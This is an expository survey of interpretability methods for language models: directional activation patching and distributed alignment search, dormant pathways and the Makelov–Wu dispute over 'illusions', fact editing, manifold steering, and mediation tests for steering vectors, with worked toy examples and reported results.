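In the Qwen model, the reasoning vector for the last layer mostly raises the probability that an answer begins with "To". Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the prompts of the unsteered model and recovered about three-quarters of that vector's improvement. The vector for the second-to-last layer also promotes "To", but it favours words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that begin code comments. Both vectors improve the model's accuracy in mathematics, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that they do different things.

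## Interventions that work through routes the model does not normally use

To test a single feature, researchers often patch one direction within an activation and leave the rest alone. Such a patch can change the output through a part of the model that does nothing on normal inputs. The direction then looks like one the model uses, even though the model ordinarily gets its answer another way.

### A worked example

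Suppose a small model has three activations, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and outputs $h_2 + h_3$. On normal inputs, $h_1$ and $h_3$ are both 1 if the input has a certain property and both −1 if it doesn't, while $h_2$ is always 0, so the output equals $h_3$. Although $h_1$ contains the same information as $h_3$, it has no effect on the output. An intervention that changed $h_2$ would change the output, even though $h_2$ doesn't vary on normal inputs.

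To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher changes the base activation's projection onto $v$ to match the donor's:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[v^\top (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\, v.$$

Let the donor be $(1, 0, 1)$, the base $(-1, 0, -1)$ and the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor and base have projections $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ onto $v$, so the patch adds the difference, $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$, to the base. The result is $(0, 1, -1)$, and the output moves from −1 to 0.

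| Patch | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | 0 |
| $h_3$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together does not change the output, but patching only the direction $v$ moves the output halfway to the donor's. The two inputs differ by 2 along $h_1$. Because $v$ points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, patching it writes half of that difference into $h_2$, which affects the output.

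Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a paper that first appeared as a preprint in 2023, call a direction like $h_1$ causally disconnected, because no value of it changes the output. A direction like $h_2$ is dormant: giving it values from other normal inputs has almost no effect, but an unusual value can have a large one. If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with a disconnected direction $d$ and the rest of it lies along a dormant direction, the patch moves the dormant direction by

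$$\sin\alpha \cos\alpha \; d^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This is largest at 45 degrees, as in the example, where it equals half of 2.

Ablating $v$ would not expose the problem. The average projection onto $v$ is 0, so ablation sets the base's projection to 0. This gives $(-0.5, 0.5, -1)$, with an output of −0.5. Half of the output then seems to depend on $v$, a direction that the model doesn't use.

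### Distributed alignment search

An optimiser might choose the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which nobody would choose by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses an optimiser to learn which direction to patch.

1. The researcher chooses a place in the model and a property, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence.
2. They collect pairs of base and donor prompts, and work out what the model should answer if the base prompt had the donor's value of the property.
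3. They patch along a trial direction, measure how strongly the model favours that answer, and use gradient descent to adjust the direction. The model's own weights stay fixed.

DAS can also learn a subspace with several dimensions by rotating the activation space and patching the first few coordinates. In either case, the training objective depends only on the model's output, so it rewards any direction or subspace that produces the right answer, whether or not the model normally uses that route.

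In the worked example, suppose we search for the direction whose patch raises the output most. A search confined to $h_1$ and $h_2$ would return $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. A search over all three activations would not return $h_3$, because patching along $(1, 1, 2)/\sqrt{6}$ gives activations of $(0, 1, 1)$ and an output of 2, whereas patching $h_3$ gives an output of 1.

### An unused direction in GPT-2 small

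In the task with Mary and John, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that steers name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 away from the repeated name. Much of this signal encodes whether that name came first or second in the opening clause. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal at the last token, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the layer 8 MLP. This MLP sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no role for it in the task.

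An MLP sublayer expands its input into a longer list of hidden activations, then multiplies them by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get its update to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations per MLP and a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$ and are disconnected in the sense above.

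The base and donor prompts differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause. The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names' average logits are equal, and above 100% the wrong name's is higher. The last column shows the share of prompts on which the patch changed which name had the higher logit.

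| Place | What Makelov and colleagues patched | Fall in logit difference | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | All hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP 8 | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP 8 | Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | Whole stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

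The results for the MLP match the worked example. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer cut that preference by nearly half. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of the reduction. As in the example, the MLP's output along the direction that the name movers respond to hardly depended on the order of the names until the patch created that dependence.

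Overfitting can't explain this result, because the test prompts used names, places and a sentence template that were absent from training. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the model, not on anything it learned.

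They expect the same problem wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually contain the signal because they are computed from the stream, and $W_{\text{out}}$ can write in practically any direction, including the one the later component reads.

The direction in the residual stream has much better support. Makelov and colleagues estimated its disconnected part from the weights that three name mover heads use to read the stream, and removing that part made little difference. Of the heads they examined, only the S-inhibition heads had output along this direction that depended on the order of the names.

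Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because it is a bottleneck, so no signal can bypass the patch. This helps but does not rule out a misleading patch, since the three activations in the worked example are also a bottleneck and the misleading patch still works there. In the table, patching the learned direction in the stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, just as patching $(1, 1, 2)/\sqrt{6}$ had a larger effect than patching $h_3$. The excess might come from the same kind of mixture, or the whole-stream patch might also transfer something that opposes the change.

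### Editing facts where the model does not store them

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, they trained a direction to turn one answer into the other, such as "Paris" into "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Patching along these directions in the MLPs often changed the answer. Patching the whole MLP, or patching along the direction without its disconnected part, had a negligible effect.

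These patches are closely related to a method for permanently editing facts, called rank-one model editing (ROME). It changes one MLP's output matrix to

$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + a b^\top,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. Let $k$ be the MLP's hidden activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and $k'$ its hidden activation at the last token of "Colosseum". If $b^\top k = 1$, the edit adds $a$ to the MLP's output for the Eiffel Tower. Patching from $k'$ into $k$ along $v$ adds $\big[v^\top(k' - k)\big] W_{\text{out}} v$. Setting $a$ equal to that vector gives an edit with the same result at that token, so every patch along one direction has a matching rank-one edit. Unlike the patch, the edit also applies at every other token, but Makelov and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

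In the worked example, the output weights are $(0, 1, 1)$, and one matching edit changes them to $(-1, 1, 1)$. The base input $(-1, 0, -1)$ now gives 0, as it did with the patch. The edit makes the output depend on $h_1$, which previously had a weight of 0. Because the edit is permanent, it also changes the output for $(1, 0, 1)$ from 1 to 0.

This may explain why causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching, does not predict where editing a fact works best, even though it seemed to identify the layers responsible for recalling the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported this result, which Makelov and colleagues summarise by saying that rank-one edits can succeed even in layers that supposedly don't contain the fact. Such a layer may still have a disconnected direction that identifies the Eiffel Tower and a dormant one that would promote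 "Rome", and an edit can link the two.

Makelov and colleagues proved that such edits exist but did not show that the edits in the earlier study worked this way. Either way, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these effects interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the effects are probably common but reject the label. Wu and Geiger's group includes the developers of DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the published version of the paper the group criticises.

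They mainly argue that a genuine distributed representation will usually have a disconnected part too, because inputs differ along many directions at once, and these can include directions that later layers ignore. They illustrate this with a toy model like the one above, except that the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Both sides accept that $h_3$ carries the signal. Removing the part of $h_3$ that the output ignores leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector has only 20% of the effect of patching $h_3$. The $h_3$ direction therefore fails the test that Makelov and colleagues used against the MLP direction.

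However, the 20% figure depends on leaving the vector at its length of about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a length of one, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the whole effect. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 then gives activations of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote but expect it to make the failure worse.

Their point still partly holds, because the disputed direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the rescaled test. Only one direction affects the output of a model with a single output, so removing the part of either vector that has no effect leaves the same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two vectors in this toy model. It is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

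A second argument is that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In the worked example, one could describe the model with $p = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt{2}$ in place of $h_1$ and $h_2$. For a normal input $x$, which is 1 or −1, the output is then

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{q}{\sqrt{2}} + h_3 = \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x}{2} + x.$$

In this description, two active signals cancel and the patch replaces one of them, so nothing is dormant. Wu and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, can allow several correct high-level descriptions of the same network.

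They also consider the evidence from real models weak. They think reversing 4.2% of preferences looks like a failure to find anything, and they note that a logit difference can halve without changing any answer. They object to training a direction on a single pair of facts, because the resulting direction may only produce one particular answer.

The objection about facts is strong, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But the objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used separate test prompts. The low rate of reversals is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, none reversed any preferences, even though two of those heads are known to carry the position signal. The logit difference in the experiment with names averaged about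 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1.

The two groups therefore agree that these patches change the output but disagree about whether the direction is part of how the model does the task. In the toy model, normal inputs can't resolve this, because the contributions of $p$ and $q$ always cancel. In a transformer, each sublayer is a separate computation with its own output, which gives a reason to prefer some units over others. If both cancelling signals are inside MLP 8, its net contribution to the position signal is near zero in any coordinates. Wu and colleagues can fairly call the direction evidence of latent causal structure, but the direction doesn't support the claim that MLP 8 carries the position signal in normal runs.

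### Activations outside the normal range

Like strong steering, patching along one direction can create an activation that the model never produces, such as $(0, 1, -1)$, even when the base and donor are both normal. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how steering to such activations affects the output.

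In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was given questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and its activations at layer 28 were averaged for each answer. The averages for the seven days lie roughly on a loop, in order. Ordinary steering from one day to another follows a straight line, which leaves the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. Manifold steering instead follows a smooth curve fitted through the averages.

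Along the curve, the model's answer shifted through the neighbouring days in order, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities and adding up the distance from it along each path. The total was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for manifold steering. Across this task and similar ones with months, letters and ages, manifold steering did better by an average factor of 2.8. When they reversed the procedure and searched for activations that would produce normal outputs, the resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did.

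These results show that leaving the normal range can distort a model's output. They don't show that straight-line steering uses dormant pathways, because the usual components might just respond badly to unfamiliar values. A normal output also doesn't mean that the activation behind it was normal. In a counterexample from Lamsiyah and colleagues, the output is $h_2 + h_3$, as in the worked example, but the donor is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the base is $(0, 0, 0)$. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1, 1, 0)$, which raises the output from 0 to 1, the same as the donor's. Yet $h_3$, which normally produces that output, is still 0.

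The counterexample matters for SAEs because a dictionary entry that reads and writes along $(1, 1, 0)$ would distinguish the two inputs, and editing it would change the output as expected. Preserving the SAE's reconstruction error during the edit would not prevent this, because the added vector would be the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that trained SAEs contain such entries. SAE training discourages them somewhat, because writing to a coordinate that never varies worsens the reconstruction, but DAS has no such penalty.

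### Controls for a dormant pathway

The simplest control is to patch the whole component that contains the direction. If patching the direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has little or none, as in MLP 8, the direction may be acting through a route the model does not normally use. This isn't proof, because two parts of a component may both be active on normal inputs and cancel each other. The control is also useless at a bottleneck, such as the three activations in the worked example, because patching all of them restores the donor's output completely whether or not the chosen direction is a good one.

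A more specific control removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components, rescales the remainder to length one, and patches again. Most of the effect should remain, as it did for the direction in the residual stream. For an MLP, a researcher can calculate the removed part exactly from $W_{\text{out}}$. In the residual stream, the answer depends on which later components the researcher decides matter.

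It is also important to check unpatched runs. If a component carries a signal, its output along the relevant direction should vary with the property in those runs too. The S-inhibition heads pass this check, but MLP 8 does not. A researcher can then repeat the patch while holding the suspected dormant part at its original value. In the worked example, holding $h_2$ at 0 returns the output to −1, which shows that the whole effect went through $h_2$.

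Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing edits with values that occur naturally. For a dormant pathway, it is not enough to check only the value along the patched direction. In the worked example, the projection onto $v$ after the patch is $1/\sqrt{2}$, the same as for the donor. The problem is visible only in the full set of activations, where $h_2$ is 1 and $h_1$ no longer equals $h_3$.

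## Whether a steering effect passes through the feature

When steering increases a feature's activation, the feature may carry the effect to the output, or the increase may be a by-product while the steering vector changes the output through another route, such as a dormant pathway. The feature mediates the effect only to the extent that the vector changes the output by changing the feature. Two extra runs measure how much of the effect is mediated this way.

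### Two tests for mediation

In the blocking test, the researcher steers the model as before but holds the proposed mediator at its unsteered value. In the insertion test, they don't steer, but set the mediator to the value it had under steering. Write $Y(v, m)$ for the score when the researcher adds the vector $v$ and the mediator takes the value $m$. Let $m_v$ be the mediator's steered value, $m_0$ its unsteered value, and $Y(0, m_0)$ the score in the unmodified run. Then

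$$\text{share blocked} = \frac{Y(v, m_v) - Y(v, m_0)}{Y(v, m_v) - Y(0, m_0)}, \qquad \text{share reproduced} = \frac{Y(0, m_v) - Y(0, m_0)}{Y(v, m_v) - Y(0, m_0)}.$$

Suppose steering raises a score from 0 to 4, but only to 1 when the mediator is blocked. Blocking then removes 75% of the effect. If inserting the mediator's steered value in an unsteered run raises the score to 2, insertion reproduces 50% of the effect.

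The two figures differ if the mediator and some other route amplify each other. Let $m$ be 1 when the mediator has its steered value and 0 when it doesn't, and let $r$ be the same for everything else that steering changes. The formula $Y = 2m + r + mr$ fits all four runs. The mediator contributes 2 units alone, the other routes contribute 1 alone, and the last unit appears only when both are active, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. Blocking removes the mediator's 2 units and the shared unit, while insertion reproduces only the 2. The same interaction effect makes noising and denoising give different results.

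Insertion can also give a larger estimate than blocking. If two routes can each produce most of a 4-unit effect, blocking the mediator on one route might leave 3 units, while inserting it produces 3. The mediator then scores 25% on the blocking test and 75% on the insertion test, and someone who ran only the blocking test would think it was a minor contributor.

The tests are worthless if the mediator is the steered site itself. Suppose the proposed mediator is the whole residual stream at layer 10, measured just after the researcher adds the vector. Holding the stream at its unsteered value removes the vector, so the score stays at 0. Inserting its steered value adds the vector, so the score reaches 4. Both tests give 100% whatever the vector does in later layers, because they only repeat the original experiment. The same happens at any later layer if the mediator is the entire stream at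 every token position, since the rest of the model receives no other input.

A milder form of this problem can occur with a single feature at a later layer. If the feature's direction overlaps with the steering vector, and the vector reaches that layer unchanged, holding the feature fixed also removes part of the vector.

### Gate features in an introspection experiment

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports both tests for an unusual steering effect. The researchers injected vectors for concepts such as "bread" into Gemma3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When they injected the vector at layer 37, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials. It never reported one without an injection.

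Replacing the MLP output at layer 45 with its unsteered average reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. This MLP was also the only component whose steered output significantly raised detection when inserted into an unsteered run. Ablating whole attention layers had little effect.

The researchers then broke the MLP outputs into features with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They selected the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. Many gates are active by default, and steering suppresses them. Holding the gates at their unsteered values during steering reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving an unsteered model the gates' steered values raised detection to at most 25.1%. With a baseline of zero, the first intervention removed about 74% of the steering effect and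 the second reproduced at most about 64%.

Blocking the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" made no meaningful difference, and inserting them produced almost no detection, although features that write directly to the answer might be expected to do well on these tests. The gates also mattered less for naming the concept than for detecting it. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates blocked. Naming the concept must therefore depend largely on other routes.

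The gates act late in the mechanism, and the tests on them don't show how the vector switches them off. The researchers found upstream features that respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates. For six example concepts, ablating all of these features roughly doubled the activation of the most important gate. However, the evidence for this earlier link is weaker than the evidence for the gates, because there are hundreds of thousands of these features and ablating the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

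Another explanation is that steering pushes the model towards "Yes" on any question. The absence of false positives doesn't rule this out, because false positives were measured without steering. A better test used the difference between two concept vectors, $A - B$, and its opposite, $B - A$. If detection depended on a push along one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both differences triggered detection in 23.3%. A single linear push towards "Yes" therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may contribute.

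### Components that carry refusal steering

A mediator can also be a set of components instead of a feature. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for the components that carry the effect of vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. They studied three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Steering changes the generated text, so comparing activations on the two texts would confuse the effect of the vector with the effect of the different words. To avoid this, they ran the steered and unsteered models on the same text and compared them at each position where the preferred next token differed.

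They estimated the importance of every connection between components after the steered layer and called the most important ones a circuit. To test it, they steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. A circuit with about 10% of the connections was enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits. When they held the circuit at its unsteered values and let the other connections change, almost none of the effect remained.

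The second result held for circuits of every size they tried, including those too small to recover 85%. So blocking a small circuit could remove nearly the whole effect even though that circuit could not reproduce it alone. As in the invented example, the parts of the route depend on one another.

Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors obtained in three ways, all added at the same layer. In the two models they tested, the cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but for any two vectors, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit also belonged to the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

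Random circuits are a weak baseline because randomly chosen connections rarely form a path from the steered layer to the output. A circuit for a different kind of steering, such as politeness, would be a better comparison. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so the shared circuit could carry the effects of steering at that layer in general, rather than being specific to refusal.

They also tested which parts of the attention and MLP sublayers mattered, using one vector per model. The table shows how much the steering success rate fell on average when they held each quantity at its unsteered value or removed the vector's contribution to it.

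| Quantity | Drop in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to) | 8.8 |
| Attention values (what each head copies) | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 |

Most of the effect depends on what the heads copy and very little on where they attend, which agrees with Sinii and colleagues' finding for one head in a reasoning model. The routes overlap and interact, so the drops are not shares of a total. The drops show which kinds of components the effect depends on, but not whether those components represent refusal, harmfulness or something else.

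### An editable register

The gates pass both mediation tests, but they could do so while representing only a push towards "No". A stronger claim is that an intervention changes something the model uses in later computation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task in which this claim leads to a distinctive prediction.

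In the task, a state has a hidden bit and a visible part with four possible values, and a sequence of moves changes the state. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. Each move keeps or flips the bit, depending on the visible part at the time. Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules, based on the eight-element mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move.

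They then edited the residual stream at the token that states the current hidden bit. Let $s$ be the current state, $\tilde s$ the same state with the bit flipped, and $\mu$ the average stream in a given state. The edit is

$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big),$$

where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace $U$ of the 3,584-dimensional stream. Shih and colleagues call this subspace a register. The written token doesn't change.

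Suppose the bit is 1 and the edit changes it to 0. A model that computes from the edited state should then write 0 if the next move keeps the bit and 1 if the next move flips it. An edit that merely pushed the output towards 0 would produce the expected output only when the move keeps the bit.

The model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$. Agreement was about 2% after edits of the same rank in a random subspace or in the part of the stream outside the register, because the model almost always continued from the original state. Two more controls tested whether the edit supplied a state or an answer.

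- In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the next move. The model's answers matched the actual move more often than the alternative move, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$.
- In the conflicting-continuation control, they inserted activations from a real run that was in the edited state but whose next move led to the opposite bit. The model followed its own next move in 80% of $Q_8$ cases and 90% of $D_8$ cases, instead of copying the other run's answer.

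A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in every version of the model, because that token contains the bit. But the edit worked only in the version that Shih and colleagues had trained to write intermediate states. The original model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance. The result with intermediate states also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

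Shih and colleagues also used a blocking test to find the route from the register to the next state. They measured the effect as the share of answers that followed the edited state minus the share that followed the original one. For $Q_8$, ablating one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, and restoring the connection brought the effect back. For $D_8$, ablating any single connection removed at most 24%, and ablating a set of four removed 68.7% on average. The route from the same kind of register can therefore run mostly through one connection or be spread across several.

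When the model wrote its own sequence of states, the edit carried through to the final answer in 72% of $Q_8$ cases and 85% of $D_8$ cases. This is weaker evidence that the internal change persisted, because once the model has written the altered next state, it can compute the later states from the text.

### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues next tested whether ordinary steering also changes what a model computes from. They used function vectors, which are steering vectors that Todd and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). To steer with one, a researcher finds the attention heads that contribute most to a task, averages their outputs over prompts that demonstrate the task, and adds the result to the residual stream.

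On the $Q_8$ task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector is not simply a direct write to the register, because it was 2.19 times as long as the register edit and had a median cosine of 0.254 with it. But multiplying these two figures suggests that the vector's component along the register edit is about 56% as long as the edit, which could be enough to contribute to the steering effect. Adding the vector while holding the register at its unsteered value would show how much of the effect depends on that component.

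The next experiments used two ordinary language tasks, converting verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt had ten worked examples and a question. In a shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers. Steering the model on the shuffled prompt should restore the right answer to the question.

If steering recreates the state that the model normally uses, copying the final token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one at the steered layer should also work. The steering vector should also still work when rescaled to the length of the natural difference between the two prompts' final-token activations. The table shows each intervention's average effect on the log-probability margin between the right answer and an alternative, scaled so that 1 is the effect of copying the final token's activation at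 the steered layer and every later layer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, steered layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, scaled to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, same length | 0.613 | 0.085 |
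| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, they had almost no effect. So in these two settings, steering did not work by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

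The size of these ratios is weaker evidence about steering in general. Shih and colleagues chose strengths of 15 and 10 because those values gave a strong effect. If the reported lengths include those multipliers, as the description implies, the original vectors were about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural differences. The vectors also came from attention heads in later layers than the ones where the researchers added them. The natural difference at the steered layer can't include those heads' output, so there was little reason to expect the vectors and the natural differences to match in size.

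The reference intervention replaces the final token's state after every remaining layer, including the last. The next-token probabilities depend only on that last state, so the patch reproduces the correct prompt's next-token output whatever the earlier replacements do. It produced the right answer on all 64 prompts in each model, but this is poor evidence that the intermediate activations contain the task. The intervention is still useful for measuring how much switching prompts can change the output.

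The failed one-layer patch rules out only one location for the task state. The earlier tokens kept their activations from the shuffled prompt, so later layers at the final token could still get information about the wrong examples from them. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model might represent the task at those earlier positions, build it in later layers, or spread it over several places.

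The equal-length comparisons test whether the vector's direction matters or whether any equally large change would have a similar effect. In Llama, only the function vector had a clearly positive effect. In Qwen, the vector for a different task and the natural differences both did slightly better than the correct vector, while a random direction had about a third of the effect. Perhaps a large enough disturbance weakens the influence of the wrong examples in Qwen, whatever task it comes from. The two experiments differ in task, layer and strength as well as model, so they don't establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

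Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model converts the vector into a task state that no longer depends on it. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had written in response. If those layers had already built an independent task state, the effect should survive the subtraction.

In all 14 cases, across two models and four language tasks, subtracting the vector early eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction came at layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama, and by then unrelated vectors were already affecting the answer. Shih and colleagues found no evidence of an early, self-sustaining task state. But subtraction might eliminate the effect even if an independent state exists. If a layer has already removed part of the vector or moved it to another direction,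 subtracting the whole vector leaves a large push in the opposite direction.

They also kept the task fixed but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. The unsteered models usually followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse. The vectors therefore don't contain a general signal for the correct answer.

A steering vector can contain decodable information that plays no part in its effect, so researchers can also edit the vector to find out which of its contents matter. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied vectors from sentences that use a particular verb and grammatical structure, such as "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her". Adding a vector makes Llama-2-13B more likely to reuse the structure, and the size of this effect depends on which structure the verb usually takes. When the researchers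 reversed the information about this preference inside the vectors, the relationship between the verb's preference and the size of the effect reversed too. The vectors also encoded how unexpected each combination of verb and structure was, but the model did not use that information when choosing a structure.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If a vector reliably changes behaviour, it is tempting to say that its direction is the model's direction for "honesty" or "formality". Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one direction. For a small enough push, the change in the logits is approximately linear:

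$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. In the earlier model with output $h_2 + h_3$, steering by $(0, 0, 1)$ or $(5, 0, 1)$ changes the output by exactly 1, because $h_1$ has no effect on it.

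The proof requires a direction along which changing the activations doesn't affect the output. A real model may not have such a direction, because it has many more logits than dimensions in its residual stream. The same direction must also work for every prompt, although $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by showing that activations vary mainly along 57 to 139 directions, out of thousands. But changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still affect the output, as dormant pathways show.

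In their main experiment, they took steering vectors for five traits in two models and added to each vector $v$ a random vector at right angles to it. Scores from automatic classifiers changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. However, the random vectors always had length one. If $v$ is much longer than that, adding such a vector barely changes it, so we would expect similar behaviour.

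A second experiment gave contrary evidence, because adding random vectors as long as $v$ also changed the output. Adding one shifted the logits by 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen2.5-3B, and by 54% to 84% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more. But replacement also moves the activation further. If $v$ has length 1, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation by 1, while replacing $v$ with that vector moves it by $\sqrt 2$. If every direction mattered equally and the logits responded linearly, adding the vector would have $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, times the effect of replacing $v$. The Qwen ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. The Llama ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so some directions may matter less in that model.

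The experiments therefore give little support to the claim that most of the activation space is inert. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that quite different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. For example, the three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had low cosine similarities with one another but worked through much the same components. This is why mediation tests are useful even if behaviour can't identify one steering vector as the right one. Several vectors may share a mediator, which a researcher can test with each of them.

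### Whether control needs a mechanism

One could object that if steering works, it doesn't matter whether the effect passes through the feature. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who argue that interpretability researchers should choose test tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by the results. On this view, a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests on well-chosen tests is successful even if no one can identify the feature it works through.

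The objection is right that controlling a model's behavior and explaining it are separate achievements. A blocking test doesn't make a steering vector more effective, and a developer can measure effectiveness directly. Doing so also avoids relying on measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error, which can look good whether or not the method is useful.

Joshi and colleagues reply that good results on a test task support a wider conclusion only if they rule out mechanisms that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They cite earlier work in which steering vectors became miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs and edited facts reverted when someone rephrased the question. Developers can test more settings, but not every setting the model will meet after release. Knowing the mechanism helps them decide which new settings are risky. For example, a developer who knew that part of the function vectors'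 effect was tied to particular output labels would expect trouble when the labels changed.

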